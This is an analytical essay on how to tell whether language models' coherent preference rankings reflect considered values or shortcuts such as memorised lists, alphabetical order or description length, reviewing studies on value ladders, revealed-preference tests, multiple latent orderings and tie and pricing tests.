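Giving one consideration strict priority can be a serious moral position rather than a shortcut, as when someone refuses to lie for any amount of money. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that basic liberties take priority over economic gains. In his view, a society under reasonably favourable conditions may not restrict freedom of conscience to make its members richer by any amount. Rawls called this a lexical order, another name for a lexicographic order.

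A coherence score can't distinguish a considered view from a crude rule. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tests whether a model ranks violations of seven moral principles in a fixed order. A model could pass because it had a considered order of priorities, or because it reacted to how harsh the name of each violation sounded.

The content of the first attribute is a better clue. A model that gives priority to liberty should recognise a loss of liberty even when the description doesn't use words such as "freedom" or "rights", for example when residents need a permit to leave their district. It should also distinguish minor restrictions from severe ones. When two societies are equally free, it should compare them in other respects, as Rawls would by considering the prospects of the worst-off. A model that responded only to the word "freedom" would have to choose on an arbitrary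 basis, such as the position of the options.

A considered priority also has limits that its holder can explain. Rawls allowed restrictions on liberty where social conditions don't yet permit people to exercise it effectively. If a model's output gives the same reason, its choices should change under those conditions and stay the same under others.

Asking the model for its reasons helps only a little. In Freedman and Toni's experiments, the attribute a model named as most important was the one that best explained its choice in only 61.0% of cases. The two matched much more often when one attribute clearly dominated. They differed in only 11.0% of cases in the quarter with the widest gap between the two strongest influences, compared with 42.0% in the quarter with the narrowest gap. A model that gives one consideration strict priority should therefore usually name it when explaining its choices,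 and frequent mismatches would be a reason to doubt that the model has such a priority.

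## Memorised rankings

Alphabetical order and "most lives saved" both derive an outcome's score from its description. A model could also memorise the order of a particular list. It would remember the positions of the kayak, the horse and the asteroid impact, and answer each question by comparing two positions. This is still an item-level rule, so it produces no cycles. But the model would have no score for an outcome that wasn't on the list, and couldn't work one out from the scores it has.

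Swapping the order of the options wouldn't expose a memorised ranking, because each outcome keeps its place. Paraphrasing an outcome might not expose it either, because a model that recognises "Someone gives you a kayak" as the outcome it learned as "You receive a kayak" can use the same place for both.

### What a ranking costs to store

A model that memorises a ranking has far less to store than one that memorises every answer separately, and a rough ranking takes up less still. For 500 outcomes, the amounts are:

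| What the model stores | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for every pair | 124,750 | 15,594 |
| A 9-bit rank number for every outcome | 4,500 | 563 |
| The full order, as compactly as possible | 3,767 | 471 |
| One of six levels for every outcome | 1,293 | 162 |

Even a ranking with only six equal levels would roughly match GPT-4o's utility fit. A ranking also needs fewer bits per pair as the list grows. Doubling the list to 1,000 outcomes roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but the ranking grows only to about 8,530 bits.

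A neural network is unlikely to store anything this compactly, and it must also link each description to its place in the ranking. Even so, capacity is no obstacle, because a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 billion bytes, about 34 million times the size of the ranking.

It is less clear that training would produce a memorised ranking, since a rule like alphabetical order is simpler. Memorising becomes more useful when the same outcomes keep coming up and no simple rule fits the model's initial leanings. Outcomes keep coming up if the developer uses a fixed list. Five hundred outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so a developer could penalise cycles for a long time without adding any new outcomes. If every batch contained new outcomes, remembering the old ones wouldn't help. No published experiment seems to have compared training on a fixed list with training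 on new outcomes.

Remembering a ranking isn't a fault in itself. Someone who has eaten at every restaurant in town can remember which of two she prefers without reconsidering the food, the price and the noise each time. But she can also use those considerations to judge a new restaurant, while a model that had only memorised a list could not judge a new option this way.

### Why held-out pairs can't expose it

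Suppose a model prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to a kite, the kite to a mug and the mug to a lamp. Five outcomes form ten pairs, and if the preferences are transitive, these four answers determine the other six. A utility function fitted to the four answers would therefore predict the six held-out answers perfectly, whether the model had weighed the outcomes or memorised their order. In a ranked list of 500 outcomes, the 499 comparisons between neighbours determine the answers for all 124,750 pairs.

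Researchers don't know in advance which outcomes are neighbours, so they have to ask about more pairs than this. The held-out pairs still contain only familiar outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses 136 to 168 outcomes per subject area and holds out 459 to 701 pairs. In the smallest set, each outcome appears on average in about 7 held-out pairs and 128 pairs available for the fit.

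The same study checks whether fitted utilities rise with the number of people or animals saved. This tests the content of the ranking, but a model that had memorised a sensible ranking would pass, because every outcome in the check was also used to fit the utilities.

### Testing with new outcomes

A test for memorised rankings needs held-out items. It could work as follows:

1. Before training, the researcher sets some outcomes aside and keeps them out of every comparison.
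2. After training, the researcher studies how the model ranks the familiar outcomes, and predicts from this where each new one should fall.
3. The model compares each new outcome with familiar ones from across the ranking. If its answers are consistent, nine comparisons are enough to find a place among 500 outcomes, because there are 501 possible places and 2^9 is 512.
4. The researcher checks the actual places against the predictions.

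Suppose a model ranks 500 outcomes, with "A clinic treats 4,000 patients" 60th and "A clinic treats 40 patients" 210th. A new outcome, "A clinic treats 400 patients", should fall between them. If the model placed it at random, it would fall there about 30% of the time. If the model placed ten separate outcomes at random, each with an equally wide correct range, the chance that all ten would fall in the correct range is about six in a million.

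The predictions in step 2 are essential because a model can rank new outcomes consistently without using their content. If it always preferred the familiar outcome, every new outcome would rank below all the old ones, and no cycle would include both old and new outcomes.

Predictions can be more precise when outcomes differ only in amount. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the amount and a and b are constants for each good. If 10 patients have a utility of 0.2 and 1,000 have a utility of 1.0, the curve predicts 0.6 for 100. The researchers report that GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing follow such curves very closely. A list of unrelated memorised scores would be unlikely to fit so well. However, they fitted the curves to all the amounts, rather than withholding some to test the predictions, and excluded cases where the fit was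 poor.

The test is also more informative if the new outcomes differ from the old ones in several respects and the predictions don't all depend on one feature. Otherwise, a model could place "A clinic treats 41 patients" next to "A clinic treats 40 patients" just because the descriptions are almost identical. A model that always chose the larger number would put 400 patients between 40 and 4,000 even without a memorised ranking.

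### Studies that share a list

Reusing a list makes results easier to compare, but it also gives models more chances to encounter the test material. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* measures preferences over a bank of 500 concepts that Tan and colleagues used earlier in 2026. *Incoherent Values?* draws on the list Mazeika and colleagues assembled, which it counts as 510 outcomes in 30 categories. It removes eight categories, containing 149 outcomes, because their outcomes could not reasonably be ordered from worse to better, and builds 100 validated value ladders from the rest. The rungs of each ladder are new variations on an old outcome, so they are newer than held-out pairs but not as new as unrelated outcomes.

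Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the material later used to test it. Reusing test material makes this possible but doesn't show that it has happened. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested came out before their paper, so a published list can't explain those models' scores. Later models may have been trained on the list, which could help them recognise the outcomes, but it contains none of the 3,767 bits needed to specify their order. To memorise the order, a model would also need comparisons or a published ranking in its training data.

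*Pre-training interventions* used the concepts only to measure the models, and trained the models on unrelated documents. The models became less decisive after training, whereas memorising a ranking of the concepts should have made them more decisive.

A developer might also use a public list to choose between versions of a model. Choosing the best of 1,000 versions supplies at most about 10 bits of information about the list (log₂ 1,000), far too little to determine a ranking, but the choice could still favour a version that had adopted a simple shortcut. Training directly on the list is a greater risk, because each comparison can supply information about the order. A high score on the same list could then reflect memorisation, and the developer would need new outcomes to test for it.

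### Training a model to follow a citizen assembly

Some researchers have trained a chosen set of preferences into a model and then tested it on new questions. These experiments can show whether trained preferences extend beyond the training examples, but they don't test a coherence penalty.

Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly. For each question, a larger Llama model played six citizens. Their ages, occupations, incomes and other details came from US census data, and their political parties were assigned at random. The share of votes for each outcome became the training target. If four citizens voted for a kayak and two for a horse, the model learned to choose the kayak with a probability of two thirds.

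The data covered 373 outcomes and 12,746 questions, of which 10,196 were for training and 2,550 for testing. Agreement with the assembly's majority on the test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, so disagreements fell by about two thirds.

The researchers divided the data by question, not by outcome. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the test questions almost certainly paired outcomes that the model had already seen dozens of times, and a memorised ranking could do well on them. If the assembly had followed a single ranking without error and the questions were a random sample of pairs, a program that only counted each outcome's wins in training would predict roughly 94% of the remaining answers. The program would probably do worse on the actual votes, which were noisier, but 90.6% is not high enough to rule out memorisation.

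The researchers could get a clearer answer by splitting the data by outcome, training on pairs from 300 outcomes and testing on pairs only from the other 73. The model's agreement on the new pairs should stay near the original 73% if it had only memorised places for the 300 outcomes, and rise towards 91% if it had learned what the assembly cared about.

Mazeika and colleagues give two other reasons to think the training generalised. One is that the model's political bias visibly decreased on a set of US policy proposals. This is evidence from held-out items only if the proposals were not among the 373 training outcomes, which the paper doesn't specify.

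The other measure is how often the model's answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, matched the option with the highest utility. This fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, which the researchers describe as mostly preserved. The result is hard to interpret because the model and the assembly already agreed on most pairs before training, so many of the model's open-ended answers would still match the new utilities even if training had not changed them.

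### Training in an attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster installed a formula instead of a set of votes. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to value an investment portfolio at

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation in percent, and β sets how strongly the model avoids risk. They chose two targets for β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. The original model's choices implied a value of about 0.0091.

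Suppose one portfolio has a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 40%. When β is 0.0001, their values are 7.98 and 11.83, so the model should choose the riskier one. When β is 0.0045, their values are 7.26 and 4.15, so it should choose the safer one.

For each training question, the researchers calculated the difference in value and adjusted the model until its log-odds matched a fixed multiple of that difference. They then estimated β from its choices on menus, or pairs of portfolios, that they had not used in training:

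| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | Variation explained by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 99.9% |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 99.4% |

Buchanan and Foster's published estimates miss the two targets by about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors, which contradicts their statement that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The misses hardly matter in practice. For the lower target, the error changes the difference in value between any two test portfolios by at most about 0.04.

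The test menus were new, but the portfolios in them were less likely to be. The test used returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Training covered wider ranges, 2% to 26% and 10% to 80%, in finer steps, so every test portfolio lies on the training grid. For the higher target, the main training menus had enough entries for each of the grid's 1,421 portfolios to appear about nine times on average. The researchers jittered some of the values, which may have reduced the number of exact matches. The test is therefore closer to one on held-out pairs than the phrase "unseen menus" suggests.

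Memorisation is still an unlikely explanation. The model would have had to learn over a thousand separate scores that happened to follow the formula, when it could learn one smooth function of two numbers. The training also rewarded that function directly by changing a portfolio's return or risk slightly and checking that the log-odds changed by the right amount. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to trade off return against risk and apply the trade-off to new combinations. It doesn't show that the trade-off extends beyond the training range. Training only on standard deviations up to 40% and testing at 55% would be a simple test of this.

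Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to portfolio choices that the model makes in a single token, without reasoning first. A model with the installed attitude might not apply it to insurance or to a choice between medical treatments.

Even a precisely installed formula did not make the model fully coherent. With the higher target, 5 of 120 test triples formed a cycle. The training objective includes a small penalty on cycles, but it also specifies the right direction for each comparison, so the experiment doesn't test what coherence pressure alone produces. The penalty's contribution is also unclear, because the researchers don't mention any triples when they describe this model's training data.

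*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) separates training from testing more sharply, by leaving whole subject areas out of training. After fine-tuning, the error on these new domains was within 0.03 of the error on familiar ones for five of the six models, and the sixth had a lower error on the new domains. A memorised ranking couldn't produce this result, because it wouldn't include outcomes from a new domain. However, the errors measure how well a model applies utilities when making a decision, which is a different skill from forming its own ranking.

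The researchers also held out some framings, which present decisions with a different payoff structure. The models that reasoned before answering had more trouble with these. Their fine-tuned versions beat both untrained comparison methods on every test except some that used a new framing. Training carried over more reliably to new subject matter than to new kinds of decision.

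## Telling shortcuts apart by the choices alone

A researcher who sees only a model's choices can change the questions and see how the choices change. Each shortcut depends on something different, such as an option's label or the number of lives it saves, so a given change can affect the choices one shortcut produces but not those of another. The table gives the result each shortcut should produce in eight tests. Relabelling means moving the label "A" to the option printed second.

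| Test | Always "A" | Alphabetical order | Largest number | Lives saved only | Memorised ranking | Integrated values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Choice flips | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Relabelling | Choice flips | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Paraphrase | Same choice | Often flips | Same choice | Same choice | Same, if recognised | Same choice |
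| Held-out item | Ties with everything | Placed by spelling | Placed by number | Right place only if lives differ | No reliable place | Right place |
| Improving one option | No effect | Depends on spelling | Only if a number rises | Only if it saves more lives | No reliable effect | Wins at least as often |
| Varying amounts | No effect | Almost no effect | Prefers more of anything, even harm | Follows lives only | No reliable effect | Follows every amount that matters |
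| Allowing a tie | Few ties | Few ties | Ties when numbers match | Ties when lives match | Few ties | Ties on close calls |
| Prices instead of choices | Ranking disappears | Ranking disappears | Ranking may survive | Ranking survives | Ranking may disappear | Ranking mostly survives |

The first six rows follow from the definitions of the rules. The last two are guesses, because a rule that a model learned for choosing between "A" and "B" might not apply when the model can declare a tie or has to name a price.

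### Tests that should change the answer

In the first three tests, a good model keeps its choice. These tests are useful but easy to pass, because a model that ignores the change also keeps its choice. Each one therefore needs to be paired with a test in which the right answer changes.

Suppose a model has to choose between "A clinic treats 40 patients" and "A clinic treats 30 patients". It should pick the first clinic, pick it again when a researcher paraphrases the description, and switch to the second when the researcher lowers 40 to 20. A model that always picks the first clinic passes the paraphrase test but fails when the number changes. If the researcher counts a success only when all three answers are right, this model scores 0% and a model that flips coins scores 12.5% on average.

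A model that always picks the larger number would still score 100%. The researcher can catch it by adding a question in which more is worse, such as a choice between floods that destroy 40 homes and floods that destroy 30. A model that only counts the people helped or harmed would pass that question too, but it would fail one that compares two clinics treating the same number of patients, one for mild headaches and the other for malaria. Each added question tests for a particular shortcut, so this method can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

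### Value ladders

*Incoherent Values?* goes furthest with the idea of improving one option. Each of its 100 value ladders has seven tiers, with the original outcome on tier 4, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. On one ladder, a human feels a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes on tier 1, is happy on tier 4, and feels happier than ever before on tier 7.

The models first compared versions from the same ladder, and picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. They then compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives, answering each question ten times in each order. As an outcome improves, a model should choose it over a given alternative at least as often. The rates at which a model chose a ladder's seven tiers over one alternative form a curve, which counts as monotone if it never falls. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and on average only 59.5% were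 monotone.

The table shows eight of the 16 configurations. The last column gives the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, including curves that also contain a drop.

| Model | Better version chosen within a ladder | Monotone curves | Rising curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
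| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | not reported | 10.1% | 87.4% |

Reasoning before answering raised the share of monotone curves by 17 to 33 percentage points in all three GPT-5.4 models, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Model size did not reliably predict the share, since GPT-5.4 Mini had a higher share than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

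The paper also finds large differences between subjects. With reasoning off, models averaged 68% on life and species but only 38% on personal freedom. The first average covers four ladders and the second covers three, so a few badly written tiers could account for much of the gap.

### How much of this is chance?

Requiring a curve never to fall is a harsh standard when the rates are noisy. Suppose the model picks each of two neighbouring tiers over the alternative with a probability of 50%. With twenty independent answers per tier, the two rates are equal 12.5% of the time. The higher tier gets the lower rate in half of the remaining cases, so a drop appears by chance about 44% of the time. If all seven tiers were at 50%, only about 0.2% of curves would never fall.

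This calculation doesn't apply directly to *Incoherent Values?*, because the study used temperature 0, where a model almost always gives its most probable answer. The ten repeats in each order are nearly identical, so sampling noise is small, but an incidental detail of the wording can change all ten answers at once. If wording decided the answer for each order of each pair like a separate coin flip, two equally good tiers would show a drop 31% of the time, however often the researchers repeated the questions. The test for a rising trend also treats the repeats as independent answers, so it overstates how much evidence they provide.

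The paper's main safeguard is an audit of the ladders. GPT-5.5 had to choose the better of two tiers at least 95% of the time and put all seven tiers in the right order when it saw them together. The audit also checked whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 of the original 146 ladders passed that check on all six steps, and 115 were kept despite inconclusive results. The paper acknowledges that models may not be able to tell some neighbouring tiers apart.

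An appendix defines two checks for chance drops, but the published tables don't include the results of either. One check redraws the answers 2,000 times at the observed rates and treats a drop as genuine if fewer than half of the redrawn curves are monotone. This check would wrongly find a genuine drop in a curve that was exactly 50% at every tier, because only 0.2% of its redrawn curves would be monotone. The other check counts a drop only if the two tiers' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. This is very cautious, because a fall from 10 answers out of 20 to 2 out of 20 would not count.

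Chance alone still seems unlikely to explain the result. Even if all the mistakes within ladders were between neighbouring tiers, the models would have chosen the better neighbour about 90% of the time. If a single Thurstonian ranking with equal variances produced such choices, about 97% of curves would be monotone, even with twenty noisy answers per tier. In fact, 59.5% were. But this calculation assumes that comparing two versions of a sentence is as noisy as comparing either one with something unrelated. Direct comparisons may well be easier, because a model only has to rank "mild" below "strong" to get them right.

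Wording could also explain some individual drops. In the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid compares levels of human happiness with saving one alligator from death, and its preference for the happiness falls between tiers 3 and 4 and again between tiers 6 and 7. In the happiness ladder shown there, tier 3 has 22 words and tier 4 has only seven, so a model that favoured longer descriptions would show a drop between them. Since every fourth tier is an original outcome and the others are newly written, researchers could check for this by rewriting tier 4 at the same length as its neighbours.

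### What the shortcuts would score on a ladder

A flat curve never falls, so it counts as monotone. This means that several shortcuts would get an excellent score against the fixed alternatives:

| Rule | Better version chosen within the happiness ladder | Curve against the alligator | Monotone? | Rising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coin flips | 50% | Scattered around 50% | 0.2% of the time | 5% of the time |
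| Always "A" | 50% | 50% on every tier | Yes | No |
| Alphabetical order, digits first | 52% | 0% on every tier | Yes | No |

The alphabetical rule always chooses the alligator because its description starts with "1". Within the ladder, the rule picks the better version in 11 of the 21 pairs, about what chance would give.

Flat curves also affect the comparison between real models. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, 80.1% of curves were monotone but only 58.0% were significantly rising, so at least 22% of its curves passed the monotonicity test without a measurable response to the improvements. This needn't be a fault, since a model that would always rather save a species than receive a small sum of money should have a flat curve. Across all 16 configurations, the share of monotone curves and the share of significantly rising curves correlate at about −0.54, and switching from one measure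 to the other would nearly reverse the ranking of the models.

A better score would require the model to choose the better of two versions on the same ladder and to have a curve that rises without falling at any point. It would also use alternatives close in value to the middle of the ladder, so that an improvement could change the model's choice.

### Null models and power

Economists have long known that a test of rationality can be too easy to pass. They check for this with a null model, a simulated chooser that lacks the property under test. The power of the test is the probability that such a chooser fails it.

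*The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced the standard null model for spending decisions, a consumer who picks at random from the baskets that use up the budget. In the earlier example, a shopper has $10 on each of two days, and the prices of apples and loaves change from $1 and $2 to $2 and $1. The shopper's choices contradict each other only if each day's basket would have been affordable on the other day. This is true of a third of the possible baskets on each day, so random choices produce a contradiction 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of the time. The test therefore has a power of 11%, and a shopper choosing at random would pass it 89% of the time.

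More budgets give a test more power if they cross, meaning each allows some baskets the other rules out. In *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) note that household data often provide a weak test because incomes grow each year while relative prices hardly change. Later budgets then include almost everything that earlier ones allowed. The paper also cites an experiment in which even very drunk people made choices fairly consistent with the axioms.

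In 1991, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed an index that accounts for how easy a test is to pass. It subtracts the share of random choosers who pass from the share of real choosers who do. If 95% of shoppers passed the two-day test, which random choosers pass 89% of the time, the index would be only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06. If 60% passed a test that random choosers passed 2% of the time, it would be 0.58, which is much better evidence of real preferences.

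Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by assuming that a consumer behaves randomly until the data show otherwise. They use permutations, or reshuffled versions of the data, to represent random behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* includes a similar check, which predicts held-out choices from the tier and the alternative, then repeats this 200 times with the tiers shuffled. The predictions scored 91.8% on average with the real tiers and 66.4% with shuffled ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The tiers clearly affected the models' choices, even though many curves contained drops.

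Random choice is a weak baseline for finding shortcuts, because any item-level rule easily scores higher on coherence. Researchers should instead use each suspected shortcut as a null model and measure how often it would pass the coherence test.

### Budget rules that always pass

Two mechanical rules show how large the difference can be. Their choices satisfy the conditions of Afriat's theorem at any prices and over any number of budgets, so their efficiency index is always 1.

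- Spend everything on the first good. Whenever this rule could have afforded one of its other baskets, that basket contained no more of the first good than the one it bought. Its revealed preferences therefore always run from more of that good to less, and can never form a contradiction.
- Spend half the money on each good. This rule maximises the product of the two quantities. With $10, apples at $1 and loaves at $2, it buys five apples and 2.5 loaves, for a product of 12.5. Four apples and three loaves also cost $10, but their product is only 12.

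Neither rule depends on what the goods are. A model could apply either one to food and medicine, or to food and gravel, and get the same perfect score. Testing more budgets would almost always detect random choice but never these rules.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) acknowledge this limit for people in *Who Is (More) Rational?*. They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 random budgets each to divide between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with each equally likely. They point out that someone might pass the consistency test by using a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem, and that the person's choices might then not reveal their true preferences.

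The accounts are equally likely to pay out, so a sensible person should treat them alike. The published version of the study, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), therefore adds a mirrored copy of each decision, with the prices and the chosen amounts swapped between accounts, and tests the real and mirrored decisions together.

Suppose someone with $10 buys five points in the first account at $2 each, even though points in the second cost $1. The mirrored decision swaps the prices and puts five points into the second account. In each case, the basket chosen in the other would have cost only $5, so the decisions contradict each other and the efficiency index falls to 0.5. Mirroring therefore detects the rule of spending everything on the first account. It doesn't detect the rule of spending half on each, because that rule already treats the accounts alike. Mirroring would also make no sense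 for apples and loaves.

In people, a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. But nobody had trained these people to score well, so we can't infer from this what a similar score would mean in a model trained to do so.

GPT-3.5's near-perfect efficiency index in the budgeting tasks that Chen and colleagues set in 2023 is less impressive given that both of the rules above would score 1. According to Andrews, the tests had enough power for their purposes, so the model is unlikely to have chosen at random. It could still have followed a mechanical rule, and the baskets it chose could help to show whether it did. If a model spends 50% on each good at every price and in every domain, it is probably following a formula. If it divides its budget differently for food than for risky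 investments, and adjusts when a price changes, it is at least responding to what it is buying.

### Several rankings in one model

Inconsistent choices don't always come from noise or a lack of preferences. Suppose a model has three rankings of x, y and z, and uses each one a third of the time:

- x over y over z
- y over z over x
- z over x over y

Suppose a model answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability: x over y over z, y over z over x, or z over x over y. It picks x over y in two thirds of answers, y over z in two thirds, and z over x in two thirds. The combined choices form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in elections in 1785.

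*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests this explanation on seven open models. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, people by who should be sacrificed in a car accident, cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, and every pair appeared in both orders, with four wordings and random labels.

The study's statistical model gives each ranking k a weight π_k, a score θ_k for every item, and a probability α_k of choosing at random. The probability of picking x over y is then

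P(x over y) = Σ π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_k(x) − θ_k(y)) ]

where σ is the logistic function and the sum runs over up to five rankings. The paper summarises the weights as an effective number of rankings. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while a 90/10 split counts as about 1.4.

| Model | Accident victims | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
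| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly. Values above 4 also need caution, because the method recovered up to four rankings well from simulated data but did worse with five.

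Human answers to the accident questions had an effective number of rankings of 2.57. The most common ranking, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives. Gemma 4 had only one ranking, which resembled the most common human one.

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. Four of the seven models seemed to have more than one ranking of cities by population, though population is a matter of fact. Denver is 19th, but DeepSeek-R1 placed it 41st in its main ranking and third in two others. The paper calls this structured confusion.

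Allowing several rankings usually improved predictions of held-out pairs, most of all for half-lives and accident victims. The paper says the gains were smaller on jokes and populations because a single ranking nearly dominates there. That explanation fits poorly with its estimates of the number of rankings, which are well above 1 for five of the seven models on jokes and four on populations.

The case against a single ranking also depends on an assumption about noise. The study tests strong stochastic transitivity, which must hold if there is one ranking and every item has the same kind of noise. It need not hold in the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, where each outcome has its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 3, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 7.5. The model then picks x over y 97.7% of the time, y over z 63.8% and x over z 85.6%. Strong stochastic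 transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 97.7%, so it fails here even though there is only one ranking. But unequal variances can't produce a real cycle, such as the one GPT-OSS showed between an athlete, an executive and an old woman. The study also can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated between items, a limitation stated in the paper.

These results make shortcuts harder to find. A model might rank outcomes by lives saved in most answers and by the length of the description in the rest. Its overall cycle rate would combine both kinds of answers, and training it to avoid cycles could strengthen either rule. A researcher could get some evidence by asking all the questions in one conversation, then repeating this in new conversations. If the model samples a ranking once per conversation and keeps it, its answers should be consistent within each conversation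 even when different conversations disagree. The model could also produce this pattern by avoiding contradictions with its earlier answers, so the test would need new outcomes and reworded questions.

### When a model may decline to choose

Forced choices hide ties, so one test is to allow ties. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) did this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They asked the models to compare the values in the abstract and to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict. The models had to pick a side in one format, but could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the other.

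Given the opportunity, the models often declined to choose. In the abstract comparisons, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral. The format also had a large effect on how well the two rankings agreed:

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher (Llama 3.1 405B rises from about 0.2 to 0.7) |
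| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The collapse in the last row is partly a result of the scoring. Mahajan and colleagues discard all neutral answers before ranking the values. They suggest that neutral answers in the abstract comparisons filter out weak preferences, which leaves a more reliable ranking. But 16 values form 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 12 comparisons remain, and each value appears in 1.5 of them on average.

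The link between capability and agreement also depends on the answer format, so testing only one format could be misleading. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models showed better agreement only when neutral answers were allowed in the abstract comparisons but not in the dilemmas. The correlation was 0.58 in that case, −0.20 with forced choices throughout, and −0.04 with neutral answers throughout.

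A high rate of neutral answers doesn't prove that a model's forced choices were arbitrary. "Depends" is a reasonable reply to an abstract question about honesty and privacy, and a model may also have learned to avoid taking sides. Researchers can distinguish these cases by including pairs in which one option is better in every respect. A model that still answers "Depends" is avoiding the choice. If it chooses sensibly in those pairs but declares ties between options that it ranked firmly under forced choice, the rankings probably came from a tie-breaker.

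### Choosing and pricing

Another test asks for a price on each option instead of a comparison between them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people often choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. For example, a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 are both worth $9 on average, but many people would choose the first and demand more money to give up the second. A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the probability of winning when they choose, and to the dollar amounts when they set a price.

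Researchers can run the same test on a model in separate conversations. Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v the share of paired prices that value it more highly, with ties split evenly. If the answers are independent, the choice and the prices disagree at a rate of

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

With c = 0.8 and v = 0.4, the disagreement rate is 0.56. Part of this may be noise, since a model with c = v = 0.5 would disagree with itself half the time. The difference between c and v, here 0.4, is a better sign of a real reversal because it is the lowest disagreement rate possible with these shares, however the answers are paired.

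Asking for prices can help reveal shortcuts because the model values each outcome alone. A rule such as "choose the option that comes first in the alphabet" doesn't help set a price. If training had taught a model this rule for forced choices only, its prices should still reflect whatever it had learned earlier about kayaks and medical care. The ranking from its prices would then disagree with the ranking from its choices across the whole list. A reversal limited to gambles with large prizes would look more like the human pattern. Since people with ordinary values also show reversals, disagreement between choices and prices can't by itself show that a model uses a shortcut.

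### A worked audit

This example uses invented numbers to show how the tests can be used together. A developer trains a model to avoid preference cycles between health programmes. A researcher then compares the model before and after training, using new programmes and 50 different pairs for each of the last four tests. In the pairs that differ in pain relief, the better programme has the longer description half the time.

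| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate | 5% | 0.2% |
| Utility fit on held-out pairs | 89% | 99% |
| Same choice after an order swap | 82% | 97% |
| Same choice after a paraphrase of equal length | 90% | 97% |
| Same choice after adding a large irrelevant number | 91% | 96% |
| Chooses the programme that saves more lives | 46 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Chooses the programme that relieves more pain, with lives equal | 40 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
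| Chooses the longer of two equivalent descriptions | 28 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Declares equivalent programmes tied, when allowed | 41 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The first five rows suggest that training worked. The trained model is more coherent, and it isn't relying on position, alphabetical order or the largest number. It also responds correctly to the number of lives saved.

The problem appears in the pain test. A model that ignored pain would choose the better programme 25 times on average, and between 18 and 32 times in about 97% of audits. The trained model chose it 27 times, which is within this range, while the original model chose it 40 times, which is far above it. Training seems to have stopped the model from taking pain into account.

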